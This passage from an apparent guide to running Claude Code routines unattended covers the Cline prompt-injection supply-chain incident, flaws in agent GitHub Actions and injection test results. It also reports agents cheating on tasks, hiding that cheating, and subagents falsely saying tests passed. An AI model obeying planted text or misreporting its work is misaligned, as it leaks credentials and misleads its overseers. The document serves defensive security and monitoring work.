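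The workflow could read the repository and edit issues, and the only secret it held directly was an Anthropic API key. But it shared a cache, which stores files to speed up later jobs, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. Someone who could run commands in the sorting workflow could plant altered files in the cache. The release workflow would then load those files while it had access to the tokens for publishing nightly releases. Those tokens could also publish production releases.

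In *Clinejection* (2026), the security researcher Adnan Khan describes finding the flaw in late December and reporting it on January 1. Khan tried three more times over the next five weeks and received only a ticket number. In tests on a copy of the repository, Claude followed the planted instructions every time.

Someone else also found the flaw. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an account named "glthub-actions" opened an issue containing hostile text on January 28, then closed it and changed its title to "user error." A maintainer who saw it the next morning would have had little reason to investigate. Khan later noticed suspicious failures in the nightly release job between January 31 and February 3.

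Khan published the flaw on February 9. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens. Cline deleted the wrong token on npm, the public registry where it publishes its command-line tool, and left the exposed one active. It checked npm's page for the organization's tokens, which listed no active ones, but that page didn't show the exposed token. The next day Khan forwarded an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced them all.

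At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only change was an added script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated 2.3.0 at 11:30, about eight hours after its release.

*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the release. The number of affected machines is unknown, because one machine can download a package several times and some downloads come from automated builds. The security company StepSecurity, where Likhith works, flagged the release after 14 minutes. Someone had published it by hand, whereas earlier releases came from Cline's automated pipeline with a signed record of their origin.

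Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the impact low because the script didn't install or start OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits this release better, since the script only installed the package. Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, but whoever held the token could have published a much more harmful release.

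The evidence that the attacker got in through the issue-sorting agent is circumstantial but strong. Khan called it the most obvious path but wasn't sure. The January 28 issue makes it more likely, since Khan has denied testing on Cline's own repository and the issue therefore probably came from the attacker.

A maintainer watching Claude sort that issue would probably have wondered why it was running unrelated commands. But the incident also depended on ordinary security failures, including ignored reports and a token that Cline failed to revoke. Khan recommended similarly ordinary precautions: denying issue-sorting agents a shell, keeping shared caches out of release jobs, and using separate publishing accounts for nightly builds.

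### Flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action

Cline's workflow used the Claude Code GitHub Action, a package from Anthropic that runs Claude Code inside a project's CI jobs. Researchers found several flaws in the Action itself in 2026.

By default, only people with write access to a repository can start the Action. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that the check for this let any GitHub App through, apparently because its developers assumed an administrator had installed the app. But anyone can create an app, and an app can open issues on public repositories where nobody has installed it. A stranger could therefore start a workflow meant only for trusted users and trick Claude into revealing credentials with write access to the code. Anthropic's own repository for the Action had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the Action for every project that used it. RyotaK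 reported the flaw on January 12, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by refusing apps by default.

RyotaK also found that any GitHub user could start Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, through the same setting that Cline had used. Anthropic described the setting as risky in its security documentation, but many projects had copied the example. The Action also posted a public summary of each run, where an attacker could read leaked secrets. With a leaked token, the attacker could edit an issue that a trusted user had opened, and a later run would treat the altered text as that user's.

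Anthropic turned off the public summaries by default and removed secrets from the environment of commands that Claude starts. It also made the Action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger. Version 1.0.94 includes the fixes. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 other ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting people without write access start the Action.

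Microsoft's threat intelligence team found a flaw in how the Action isolated Claude's tools. Shell commands ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with the secrets removed, but the file-reading tool ran outside it. In a lab test, hostile text led Claude to use that tool to read the workflow's Anthropic API key, and it could also have exposed other credentials on the machine. The test also got past the model's tendency to withhold keys and GitHub's automatic scan for leaked secrets. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in Claude Code 2.1.128 by blocking access to the sensitive system files.

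### The same weakness in three companies' agents

Security engineer Aonan Guan and two Johns Hopkins researchers tested agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and were able to hijack all three through text on GitHub. The table draws on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Agent | Source of the hostile text | Boundary that failed | What was exposed | Company's response |
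| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | Tool limits: the reviewer could run arbitrary commands | Credentials, in a review finding or a log | Blocked one command |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | Written safety instructions | An API key | Added more written instructions |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Hidden comment in an issue | Secret filtering and the network firewall | Secrets available to the agent | Called it a known limitation of the design |

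Guan considered the first two fixes partial. Google's agent kept the same tools, and Anthropic removed one command instead of allowing only the commands a security review needs. Guan didn't try to bypass Anthropic's fix, so this criticism is based only on the fix's design. It is still persuasive, because an agent that can run almost any command can usually do the same thing in more than one way.

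The Copilot attack needed a person to assign the issue to the agent. But the hostile text was invisible on the page, so that person could read the issue carefully and still assign it.

### How routines differ from the GitHub Action

None of these cases involved a routine, but that is weak evidence that routines are safe. The first flaw RyotaK reported and the Cline release both predate the launch of routines, and an attack on a routine might never become public. Many routines run on private repositories, and only the owner sees the full transcript by default.

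The GitHub Action runs inside a project's CI system, which often also holds the credentials for building and publishing the software. A routine's virtual machine on Anthropic's cloud has no automatic access to those credentials or to the release job's cache. An attack like the one on Cline would therefore have to get the publishing tokens another way, such as from an environment variable where the owner had stored one.

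Strangers also have fewer ways to start a routine. Opening an issue or posting a comment can start the Action, but neither works as a GitHub trigger for a routine. But a routine may have connectors to Slack, Linear and Google Drive, which a CI job usually lacks, so an attacker who can't steal a publishing token might steal the company's documents instead.

### The label on API text

Anthropic puts text sent with an API call or entered with "Run now" in a block marked as untrusted data, along with an instruction not to follow anything inside unless the routine's saved prompt says to. This is mainly a defense against a leaked token. Someone who steals the token can start the routine and send it text, but can't simply give it a new job.

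The protection depends on how much authority the saved prompt gives the payload. "Investigate the alert described in the payload" lets Claude treat the text as a description of a problem, while "Do what the payload says" lets whoever wrote the text control the run.

Even in the first version, a trusted monitoring tool can pass on a stranger's words. In the checkout example, a customer might type hostile text into the address field and cause an error. If the error message repeats the field's contents, the alert carries that text to Claude. The saved prompt can include an instruction to treat text quoted from logs and customers only as evidence, and the monitoring tool can leave customer input out of its alerts.

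A label is also only an instruction to the model. Google's Gemini workflow marked outside text as untrusted and warned the model about it, but Fendley and colleagues still hijacked the workflow. That test used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models probably follow such labels more reliably. It is still safer to assume that the label will sometimes fail, and to limit what a run could do when it does.

### What protects pull request text

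Anthropic doesn't document such a label for the text of a pull request that starts a run. It says only that content Claude fetches during the run "keeps its normal handling." In auto mode, that handling includes a scan of tool results, which adds a warning if it finds something suspicious. If Claude follows the hostile text anyway, the classifier may still block the resulting action, because it doesn't receive the fetched text that misled Claude.

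These defenses work best against actions unrelated to the task. They are less likely to stop an attacker who wants a favorable review. If hidden text persuades Claude to overlook a security hole, Claude still posts an ordinary review comment. The routine is supposed to post review comments, so the classifier would have no reason to block this one.

Hostile text may also be riskier in pull requests than in issues. *GitInject* (2026), which tested attacks on AI agents in CI pipelines, found that leading models resisted direct requests for secrets better in issues than in pull requests.

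A pull request contains code as well as text. When an outsider's pull request starts a run, Claude normally works from its latest commit, so if the prompt asks Claude to run the tests, the outsider's code will run on the virtual machine even without prompt injection. That code could read any environment variables and contact any server that the environment's network level allows. If Claude Code also loads skills and hooks from that commit, the outsider could change the run's instructions without getting anything merged. A routine that reviews outsiders' work should therefore only read the code and leave the tests to a CI job that has no secrets.

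### Author and label filters

An author filter is the simplest way to keep strangers from starting a run. *GitInject* recommends a similar restriction for agents that read issues, allowing only a repository's members or owners to start them. A routine's owner can list the team's accounts in the filter so that pull requests from anyone else don't start a run. However, outside contributions then get no automatic review, though they arguably need the most scrutiny.

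The filter checks who opened the pull request, not who wrote everything in it. A bot that updates dependencies often copies release notes from other projects into the pull request description, so adding the bot to the list also admits those projects' text. Strangers can comment on a colleague's pull request, and Claude may read the comments during its review. A scheduled routine that looks through open pull requests has no event to filter, so the restriction has to go in its prompt, as an instruction that Claude could fail to follow.

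Some projects also use comments to coordinate their own agents, for example to record that a check has been done. Nakibly and Babo found 47 hidden markers in 10 projects that recorded approvals or bypassed checks, and anyone who can comment can imitate them. The nightly routine suggested earlier reviews any pull request that has no review yet, so if a stranger posts a fake review, Claude might skip the pull request. The prompt should tell Claude to count only reviews posted from the routine owner's account.

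A label filter such as `needs-backport` still admits outside contributions, but it lets a maintainer look at each one before Claude does, because outside contributors normally can't apply labels.

But the maintainer may not see everything that Claude will read, and the contributor may change the text or push another commit after the maintainer looks. Fendley and colleagues describe both weaknesses. Anthropic made the GitHub Action ignore later edits, but documents no equivalent for routines. Maintainers can reduce the risk by viewing the description's source text and checking the latest commit just before they apply the label. A person also has to apply the label, because if another agent does it automatically, a stranger only has to persuade that agent.

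A team that needs firmer control can have GitHub send events to its own program. That program can drop events from unknown authors, remove HTML comments and pass the remaining text through the routine's API trigger, where it is labeled untrusted. This works only if the prompt also tells Claude not to fetch the original description from GitHub.

### Trajectory Labs' test

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist prompt injection. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen passwords. Anthropic published the results in August 2026.

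| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
| :- | :- |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% (none of 720 attempts) |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that auto mode had very little left to block. If each of the three Claude models faced 720 attempts, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160. The test is therefore good evidence that the models themselves resisted these attacks, but it can't show how much auto mode adds.

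A perfect score also doesn't rule out risk. Ten tries at one scenario are much less informative than ten different scenarios, so the estimate here counts scenarios, not tries. No successful attacks in 72 scenarios is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

Trajectory Labs had optimized the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't among those tested. A real attacker can adjust the wording to the current model and to a particular routine, especially if the routine posts public comments that show how Claude responded. Fendley and colleagues' system revised its attacks after each failure and usually needed fewer than ten rounds to succeed against the older models it was tested on. Trajectory Labs also supplied its own browser tools, so the test left out the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser tools. The test used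 software versions from July, and OpenAI had already updated its automatic reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

Willison (2026) reported on August 27 in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had since achieved code execution in auto mode with an attack outside that test set. Willison agrees with Rehberger that agents exposed to possible attackers are safe only in a sandbox. They advise running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping home directories, SSH keys and cloud credentials out of their reach.

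A routine on Anthropic's cloud already runs in a virtual machine, but the default network allowlist is too broad to restrict it much. A routine that reads strangers' text should have a narrower allowlist, and its owner also has to arrange for someone to monitor the runs.

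## How failures go unnoticed, and how to catch them

Monitoring matters even when no attacker is involved. When a routine fails at 2 a.m., the owner finds out only by opening the routine's page or by noticing that an expected result is missing.

A run can fail in four ways, and Anthropic documents causes for each.

| Failure | Documented causes | What the owner can find |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The run never starts | Expired GitHub connection, exhausted usage allowance, paused subscription, feature turned off by an administrator | No new work, and perhaps a warning on the routine's page |
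| The run stalls | Unanswered permission prompt | The prompt, in the run's session |
| The run ends in an error | Session that stopped unexpectedly or hit an error | The word "Error" beside the run |
| The run ends normally without doing the job | Blocked network request, missing connector tool, work Claude couldn't complete | A successful run, with the problem described only in the transcript |

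### Runs that never start

An expired GitHub connection stops runs immediately and turns the routine off after 72 hours. If the owner reconnects before then, the routine resumes automatically. Otherwise, the owner has to reconnect and turn the routine back on.

Suppose a routine runs at 11 p.m. from Monday to Friday, and the connection expires at 6 p.m. one Friday. Friday's run doesn't happen, no runs are due over the weekend, and by 6 p.m. on Monday the routine is off. The only sign before then is one missing summary on Saturday morning.

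Routines share a usage allowance with the owner's own sessions. When it runs out, Anthropic rejects further runs until the usage window resets, unless the account has paid usage credits turned on, so a heavy week of daytime coding can keep the nightly job from running. In *Day 28｜交給 Claude 每天自動跑，怎麼確認它真的做完？*, the developer Marcus (2026) counted 61 runs of three desktop scheduled tasks between June and August. Ten failed, eight of them because the weekly allowance had run out, and one week the team's report never appeared.

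Pausing a subscription also pauses routines, and they stay off after the subscription resumes until the owner turns them on again. GitHub events above the hourly cap don't trigger a run either.

In all these cases, a missing summary is easy to mistake for a night with nothing to report. Anthropic shows some problems as a warning under the routine's history, but the warning clears once a later run starts. If Tuesday's run goes wrong and Wednesday's starts normally, an owner who looks on Thursday won't see the warning.

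### Runs that stall

Even in auto mode, an ask rule or repeated blocks can make a run wait for an answer. A waiting run hasn't failed yet, so a script that only counts failed runs will miss it.

Marcus ran into this with a desktop scheduled task. Claude combined three commands into one line, and the app asked for approval. Approving it let Claude continue only as far as the next tool, where the run stopped again. The app offered no permanent approval, although Anthropic's instructions told users to choose one. While the run waited, the scheduler didn't start any later runs, and the history didn't show them. Setting the task to auto mode solved the problem.

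So on the desktop, one unanswered prompt can also prevent every run after it. For routines, Anthropic doesn't document what happens.

### Errors that nobody reads

In July 2026, a developer named Marcus had an automated check run on a project every morning. Windows Task Scheduler, not a routine, started `claude -p` on the developer's own computer. From July 11, every run failed with exit code 1 for about three weeks.

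The check failed because an old version of PowerShell, the Windows command shell, read the script in the wrong character encoding. This garbled the Chinese prompt, so Claude received an effectively empty request. The log recorded every failure, but Marcus hadn't opened it because he thought the check was working.

A routine wouldn't have this encoding problem, because Anthropic stores the prompt. But its owner can ignore a run history just as easily as a log file. The history is also a poor basis for counting successes, because archiving a successful run's session changes the run's status to "Cancelled."

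### Runs that succeed and achieve nothing

A run counts as successful if its session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Anthropic says this status doesn't show whether Claude completed the work in the prompt.

Suppose the deployment-checking routine tries to open the shop's test page, but the environment's network settings don't allow that domain, so the request fails with a 403 error. Claude writes that it couldn't check the deployment and finishes, and the run counts as a success. That status correctly describes the session, which started, ran and stopped normally, but Claude Code has no separate information about what the owner wanted.

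Marcus tested this using `claude -p` and a simulated scheduler. Claude had to find notifications that hadn't reached their recipients and open a ticket for each. In two tests, Claude had no permission to use its tools, and in two others, the data source always returned an error. Claude opened no tickets in any of the four, yet each test returned exit code 0 and the result "success."

In its written answers, Claude honestly reported that it had checked nothing and that this didn't mean all was well. But a scheduler that checks only the exit code would ignore those answers. A script could have caught the two permission failures, because `claude -p` lists refused permissions in its output, but nothing comparable identified the broken data source.

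Marcus also ran the task 13 times as a desktop scheduled task, and the app's history showed 13 successes. One of those runs had read the wrong data, Marcus had stopped another partway, and a script had blocked four before Claude did anything.

The Japanese case did involve a routine. berrylove, an account that describes itself as a small business run by AI agents, had two finished products waiting for a person to approve them and put them on sale on BOOTH, an online marketplace. Every morning from late August to mid-October 2026, the routine recorded that there was no work to do because the products were awaiting listing, and ended normally.

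Each of those runs worked as its owner had designed it, and a one-day wait is normal. The failure was visible only across runs, where the wait added up to seven weeks. berrylove blamed a design that required a person for too many decisions and didn't distinguish normal waits from abnormal ones. The shop had also never been open to the public, which anyone could have discovered by trying to visit it. Agents run the account, so an agent may have written this post too, and the details deserve some caution.

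### Why Claude's own report is weak evidence

Someone who read Claude's final messages would have caught the broken data source. But a final message can also contain an error that Claude hasn't detected. In another of Marcus's tests, a second run started 30 seconds after the first, while the first was still waiting for the ticket system. Each run opened two tickets, making four for two problems, and each reported that it had created no duplicates. Both reports were true within their own sessions, but neither session had information about the other.

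An agent can also cheat by following a task's wording or passing its test without doing what the user wanted. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

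The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
| :- | :- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

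Routines run on Claude, so 4.1% is the relevant figure, but the rate for a particular routine could be very different. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in 24 others would score 4%. Since a routine repeats the same job, Claude might never cheat on it, or might cheat most nights. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so an owner can't check whether they included a similar job. The figures also measure cheating rather than false reports, and an agent could cheat and then admit it.

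Asking the agent afterward isn't a reliable way to catch a failure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Most didn't admit it when asked. The models dated from July or earlier, and the newest ones may be more honest. AISI doesn't claim that the models meant to deceive anyone, but it warns that cheating could mislead users when success is hard to verify.

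### A definition of done and an outside check

Anthropic tells users to state explicitly in the prompt what success looks like. For the online shop's issue-sorting routine, "sort the new issues" is too vague to check. A better version is "every issue opened before midnight has one area label and one owner, or appears in the summary with a reason." A short program can test that by reading the issue tracker.

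The program should run separately from the routine, say at 6 a.m., and look at the tracker instead of Claude's summary. Marcus added a check like this after a coding job that used `claude -p` returned exit code 0, cost money and produced no commits. His check now counts a run with no commits as a failure.

berrylove built a more elaborate version for a weekly job on a local computer. Claude ends the job by printing a one-line status. The program that started Claude then checks whether the expected files reached the repository and whether any queued work remains. If the results contradict a status of "ok," the program changes it to "partial."

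The check can also fail. If the tracker is down at 6 a.m., the program may find no unlabeled issues because it found no issues at all. Marcus describes a team that therefore records three results: normal, problem found, and checker broken. Old data can also make a report wrong. One of Marcus's scheduled reports kept giving progress as "1/12, same as yesterday" when the true figure was 2/12, because it was reading a branch that was three days old.

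A written test can also encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The owner still has to tell Claude what the finished work should look like, but shouldn't suggest that passing the check is all that matters. The checking program should also be stored where Claude can't edit it.

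Even then, Claude could meet the definition by labeling every issue "other" and assigning them all to one person. The program can catch that by counting issues per label and per owner, but the counts won't show whether a plausible label is the right one.

Once someone suspects a problem, Claude Code can help find the cause. Since version 2.1.227, the owner can type `/schedule why did my nightly review do nothing this morning?`, and Claude checks the run's log for tool errors and refused permissions. This is much better than asking Claude whether the work went well, because the log contains evidence that Claude's summary may leave out.

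### Alerts for missing reports

Many alerts depend on the job itself to send them, so a job that never starts sends none. An alert for a missing report works the other way around:

1. The routine posts a dated summary every night, even if it only says "0 new issues."
2. At 7 a.m., a separate program looks for that day's summary.
3. If there isn't one, the program messages a named person.

This catches runs that never started, stalled, or crashed before posting, and the program doesn't have to distinguish between them. It would have exposed Marcus's broken morning check on the first day. A cron job on a server is enough, but the program shouldn't be another routine on the same account, because an expired GitHub connection or an exhausted allowance could stop both.

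It wouldn't have helped berrylove, whose routine filed a record every day. That project needed an alert for lack of progress. Its rules now require the routine to take one step to promote any product on sale that sells nothing for seven days. For issue sorting, the equivalent would be an alert when any issue has waited more than, say, three days for a decision.

berrylove also cut the number of decisions that needed a person. The human approver kept control of new accounts, spending above 1,000 yen a month, and anything published through the approver's own channels or those of existing organizations. OpenAI's Codex took over the required review before other publications. Both products went on sale the day this changed.

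A cloud routine couldn't list products because it had no browser, so the project added the weekly local job, which uses Windows Task Scheduler to start `claude -p`. This job runs with permission checks off and a logged-in browser, and berrylove warns readers not to copy it as is. When the post appeared, the job had run only a few times, by hand and under supervision. A daily message such as "two products have waited 12 days for you" might have solved the original problem with far less risk.

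Repeated failures also need a limit. When the data source in Marcus's test stayed broken, Claude reported the failure each time, but the scheduler kept starting new runs that cost money and achieved nothing. Marcus changed the scheduler to write a file named `STOP` after two failures in a row. At the next trigger, the scheduler left a note for a person instead of starting Claude. A program that calls a routine's API trigger can also stop after two failures in a row. With a scheduled routine, the person who receives the alert can turn off the schedule.

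### Memory between runs

Each run normally starts with a new session, so Claude has no information about earlier runs unless something outside the session records it. Without that record, according to *Agent Memory and State Patterns for Loops* (Talekar, 2026), a loop runs without errors but may retry the exact fix that failed yesterday.

Anthropic's November guide to always-on agents addresses this by having each run save information about what happened before it ends. The guide lists five parts of such an agent: an event inbox, timers, permissions, memory and an outbox. Memory carries information from one run to the next. In ordinary software, an outbox stores messages or actions waiting to go out, so that a crash doesn't lose them.

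The survey *Always-On Agents* counts task lists, permissions, and the effects an agent has already had on the outside world as part of the agent's state, along with its memory. For the issue-sorting routine, the tickets already in Linear are part of that state whether or not Claude has any notes about them.

If Claude keeps its memory in a notes file in the repository, the next run won't see new notes unless someone merges them or the prompt names the branch to read. Claude pushes its changes to a `claude/` branch, but the next run starts from the default branch. For issue sorting, it is simpler to keep the record in the tracker, for example as a "sorted" label that Claude adds as the final step for each issue.

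Deciding what else to save is harder. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that Claude has to choose what to remember before it knows what the next job will need. Facts such as "report 482 became ticket 911" are safe to keep, but examples of past work are riskier. In Vaid's experiments, agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and most copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected." Vaid studied agents that share a record, not one agent's notes, but a file of earlier attempts could plausibly have the same effect. If Claude once faked a test result, the owner should delete the example from the notes, not just mark it as wrong.

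### A nightly run that stops halfway

Suppose the shop's routine also reads customers' bug reports on GitHub and opens a Linear ticket for each. On Tuesday night there are ten new reports. Claude opens six tickets, and then the session ends in an error. On Wednesday morning the owner gets the alert and presses "Run now."

The prompt tells Claude to handle reports opened "since the last run," a phrase from Anthropic's example. The new session has to work out which run that means. If Claude goes back to Monday's run, it finds all ten reports and opens ten more tickets. If it goes back only to Tuesday's failed run, it finds nothing new, and four customers' reports never get a ticket.

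Marcus saw the first outcome in an earlier experiment, where a run was forcibly stopped at the third message of a batch. A new session sent the first three messages again and reported that it had sent each one only once.

If a routine adds the label "checkout" to an issue twice, or assigns the same owner twice, the second action changes nothing. Opening a ticket twice creates a duplicate, unless the team gives each ticket an idempotency key based on the original report, such as `github-482`. If the ticket system receives the same key again, it returns the existing ticket. The key shouldn't include the date or a title that Claude writes, because those could differ between runs.

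| Design | Tickets after the second run | Reports without a ticket |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude goes back to Monday's run, with no keys | 16 | 0 |
| Claude goes back to Tuesday's failed run, with no keys | 6 | 4 |
| A lock stops runs from overlapping; Claude goes back to Monday's run, with no keys | 16 | 0 |
| The ticket system checks keys; Claude goes back to Monday's run | 10 | 0 |

A lock, though a common safeguard, doesn't help in the third row because the first run was already over. A lock only makes a second run wait or give up while the first is in progress. In Marcus's test, the desktop scheduler never let runs overlap, but Claude still opened 12 tickets for two problems because each session treated them as new. When the ticket system recognized the order number and problem type, two overlapping runs produced only two tickets.

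If the ticket system can't check keys, Claude can search for the key before opening each ticket. This works when one run follows another. If two runs overlap, both may search before either has opened the ticket, so this version needs a lock. A post on tianpan.co (2026) recommends taking the lock, then checking whether the work is already done, and recording completion before releasing the lock. The lock should expire after a set time, because a crashed run can't release it.

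With keys in place, the prompt no longer has to depend on "since the last run." Claude can look at every report from the past seven days and skip those that already have a ticket, so it still picks up reports that came in while runs were skipped for several nights.

A session can also end after Linear creates a ticket but before the reply reaches Claude. If this happens on the seventh ticket, Claude's notes list six tickets when there are seven. tianpan.co suggests saving the record and the result in one database transaction, so that the database keeps either both or neither. That can't work here because the ticket is in Linear, outside the team's database. The key prevents a duplicate, since asking for the seventh ticket again returns the one that already exists.

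An outbox can also save the team from repeating Claude's work. Claude would write all ten planned tickets and their keys to a table, and a small program would open them one by one and mark each as done. If that program crashed after six, it could continue from the table without starting Claude again. A small team probably doesn't need this for ten tickets a night, but it makes more sense if the routine sends messages to customers, who can't easily ignore a duplicate.

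The prompt should also tell Claude to build the Slack summary from the tracker and list all ten of Tuesday's tickets. The second run, on Wednesday morning, opens only four tickets, or three if the seventh already exists, so a summary of that run alone would leave out the rest.

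## Reviewing the work afterwards

After a run finishes, someone still has to decide whether its work is good enough to use. In unattended work, this is mostly when people exercise judgment, and they review finished results, mainly pull requests, rather than individual actions. Auto mode also relies on this later review for edits to ordinary project files.

Reviewing the work afterwards suits code because a pull request does not change the main code until someone merges it, whereas many other results take effect immediately. If the reviewer rejects the pull request, the team loses only the cost of the run and the time spent reading.

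| Result of a run | What a reviewer can do the next morning | What the reviewer can't undo |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Code in a pull request | Reject it or ask for changes | Very little |
| Labels and assignments in the issue tracker | Restore them by hand | Work that someone has already started on the wrong issue |
| Message to a customer | Send a correction | The customer has read it |
| "Go" verdict on a deployment | Roll the deployment back | Errors that users met in the meantime |
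| Password in a public comment | Delete the comment and replace the password | Copies that strangers made |

A pull request can have effects before anyone reviews it. On a public repository, anyone can read it as soon as Claude opens it, so if Claude copied a customer's email address into the description, closing the pull request doesn't undo the disclosure.

Code may also be a small part of what unattended agents produce. Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026), in *GHAgentCI*, searched about 197,000 GitHub repositories for automated workflows that call a coding agent, and inferred each one's purpose. Of the 9,265 workflows still in place in October 2026, 38.4% mainly reviewed code, 34.4% sorted issues, and only 5.7% implemented changes. These are GitHub workflows, not routines, but Anthropic's examples for routines include plenty of the same kinds of work.

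An owner can have a routine propose some actions instead of taking them immediately. The issue-sorting routine, for example, could write its labels to a list, and a small program could apply them after someone approves. But someone would then have to give forty small approvals every morning, which is tiring. This extra step seems worthwhile for messages to customers but excessive for labels.

### Holloran's eight repositories

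*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes an unattended setup in which every code change waits for one person. Dan Holloran, a full-stack developer, has a Mac mini start `claude -p` every five hours from 1:05 a.m. to 9:05 p.m. each day, rather than using a Claude Code routine. The eight repositories include a blog, some small sites, three web applications with databases and a command-line tool.

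Each time, an orchestrator (a Claude session that finds work and hands it out) first looks for any repository whose main branch is failing its tests. It then checks for pull requests with failing CI, Holloran's comments on earlier work, and open issues. If time remains, it turns ideas from earlier pull requests into new issues. A subagent takes each task, works in a fresh copy of the repository and runs the project's checks.

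Before opening a pull request, the subagent sends its diff (the lines it added and removed) to a separate Claude process running a larger model. The subagent fixes the issues the reviewing model finds and resubmits the diff until the review returns "No issues found." The reviewing model sees the diff but not the reasoning behind it. In Holloran's experience, a model reviewing its own work in the same context mostly agrees with itself.

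The agents push from their own GitHub account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. A pull request reaches Holloran only after every CI check has passed. An attached comment, which Holloran calls the review trail, lists the checks, the number of review rounds, and any findings the agent skipped, with reasons. Holloran reads the skipped findings first. If a task depends on a decision that only Holloran can make, the orchestrator writes the question into a file under a fixed number and leaves the task blocked.

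These gates aren't equally reliable. GitHub enforces the ban on merging, and CI tests the code independently of what the agents report, so both work even if Claude misreads its instructions. The model review and the review trail seem to depend on the agents following their instructions. Holloran has already had subagents report that tests passed when those tests failed in CI. The trail is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it is weaker evidence that everything else is fine.

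Withholding the agent's reasoning stops a persuasive explanation from swaying the reviewing model, much as Anthropic does with the auto mode classifier. But the simplified command that Holloran published also withholds the original issue. The reviewing model could find a bug in the change, but it would have trouble telling that the agent had solved the wrong problem, so Holloran has to judge that.

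### Bot accounts and second reviewers

A routine's pull requests carry its owner's username, and GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. If a repository requires one approval before merging, the routine's owner therefore needs a colleague to approve its work, whereas the owner of a bot account can approve the bot's work alone.

For a developer working alone, the bot account is clearly better, since there is no colleague to ask and the bot can't merge. On a team, it could remove the second reader without anyone noticing. The team can fix this by requiring two approvals, or by agreeing that whoever set up the agent doesn't approve its work.

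Giving a routine a bot identity takes some extra effort, since a team would presumably need a separate Claude account connected to the bot's GitHub account.

### Thirty-three merges in a few hours

In November, one run of Holloran's setup opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took four hours and Holloran did nothing else, each merged pull request got about seven minutes on average. That is ample time to review a dependency update, but not much for a new feature that touches a database.

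Holloran doesn't give the size of the pull requests or say how many of the 33 needed repairs later, so the speed alone doesn't show carelessness. CI and the reviewing model had already filtered the work, and if they filtered it well, even a careful reviewer would merge nearly all of it. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts is hard to interpret for the same reason. A count of later repairs would be much more informative than the merge rate.

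Still, the setup puts steady pressure on Holloran, the only person in it. The agents turn ideas from old pull requests into new issues, so they are unlikely to run out of work, but Holloran has the same number of hours every day. A cap on open pull requests would help. By comparison, Kai Zhou's overnight agent at Nuro worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, according to Vorwerck, and Zhou could read that many properly.

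### One approval for a long experiment

Other developers approve the beginning of a job and let the agent carry on. Anthropic's *Building for the model that doesn't exist yet* is a conversation recorded at the financial technology company Ramp. In it, Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who created Claude Code, describes handing a product experiment to Claude Tag, Anthropic's Slack agent, which a whole team can share and steer.

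Claude writes the experiment and gets the first pull request merged. It uses a routine to return the next day, check that users are evenly split between the versions, and show the experiment to more of them. A couple of weeks later, it picks the version to keep and opens another pull request. "I stamped the pull request, but the rest was just Claude," Cherny says.

Cherny doesn't mention who approved the second pull request, but the decision to show the experiment to more people needed review as well as the code. A reviewer of the first pull request can check how the experiment works, but can't know whether the results two weeks later will justify that decision. Holloran's rule wouldn't necessarily catch the increase either, because the share of users who see an experiment is often set outside the repository. The team could instead have Claude stop and ask before each increase, or set in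 advance the largest share of users the experiment may reach.

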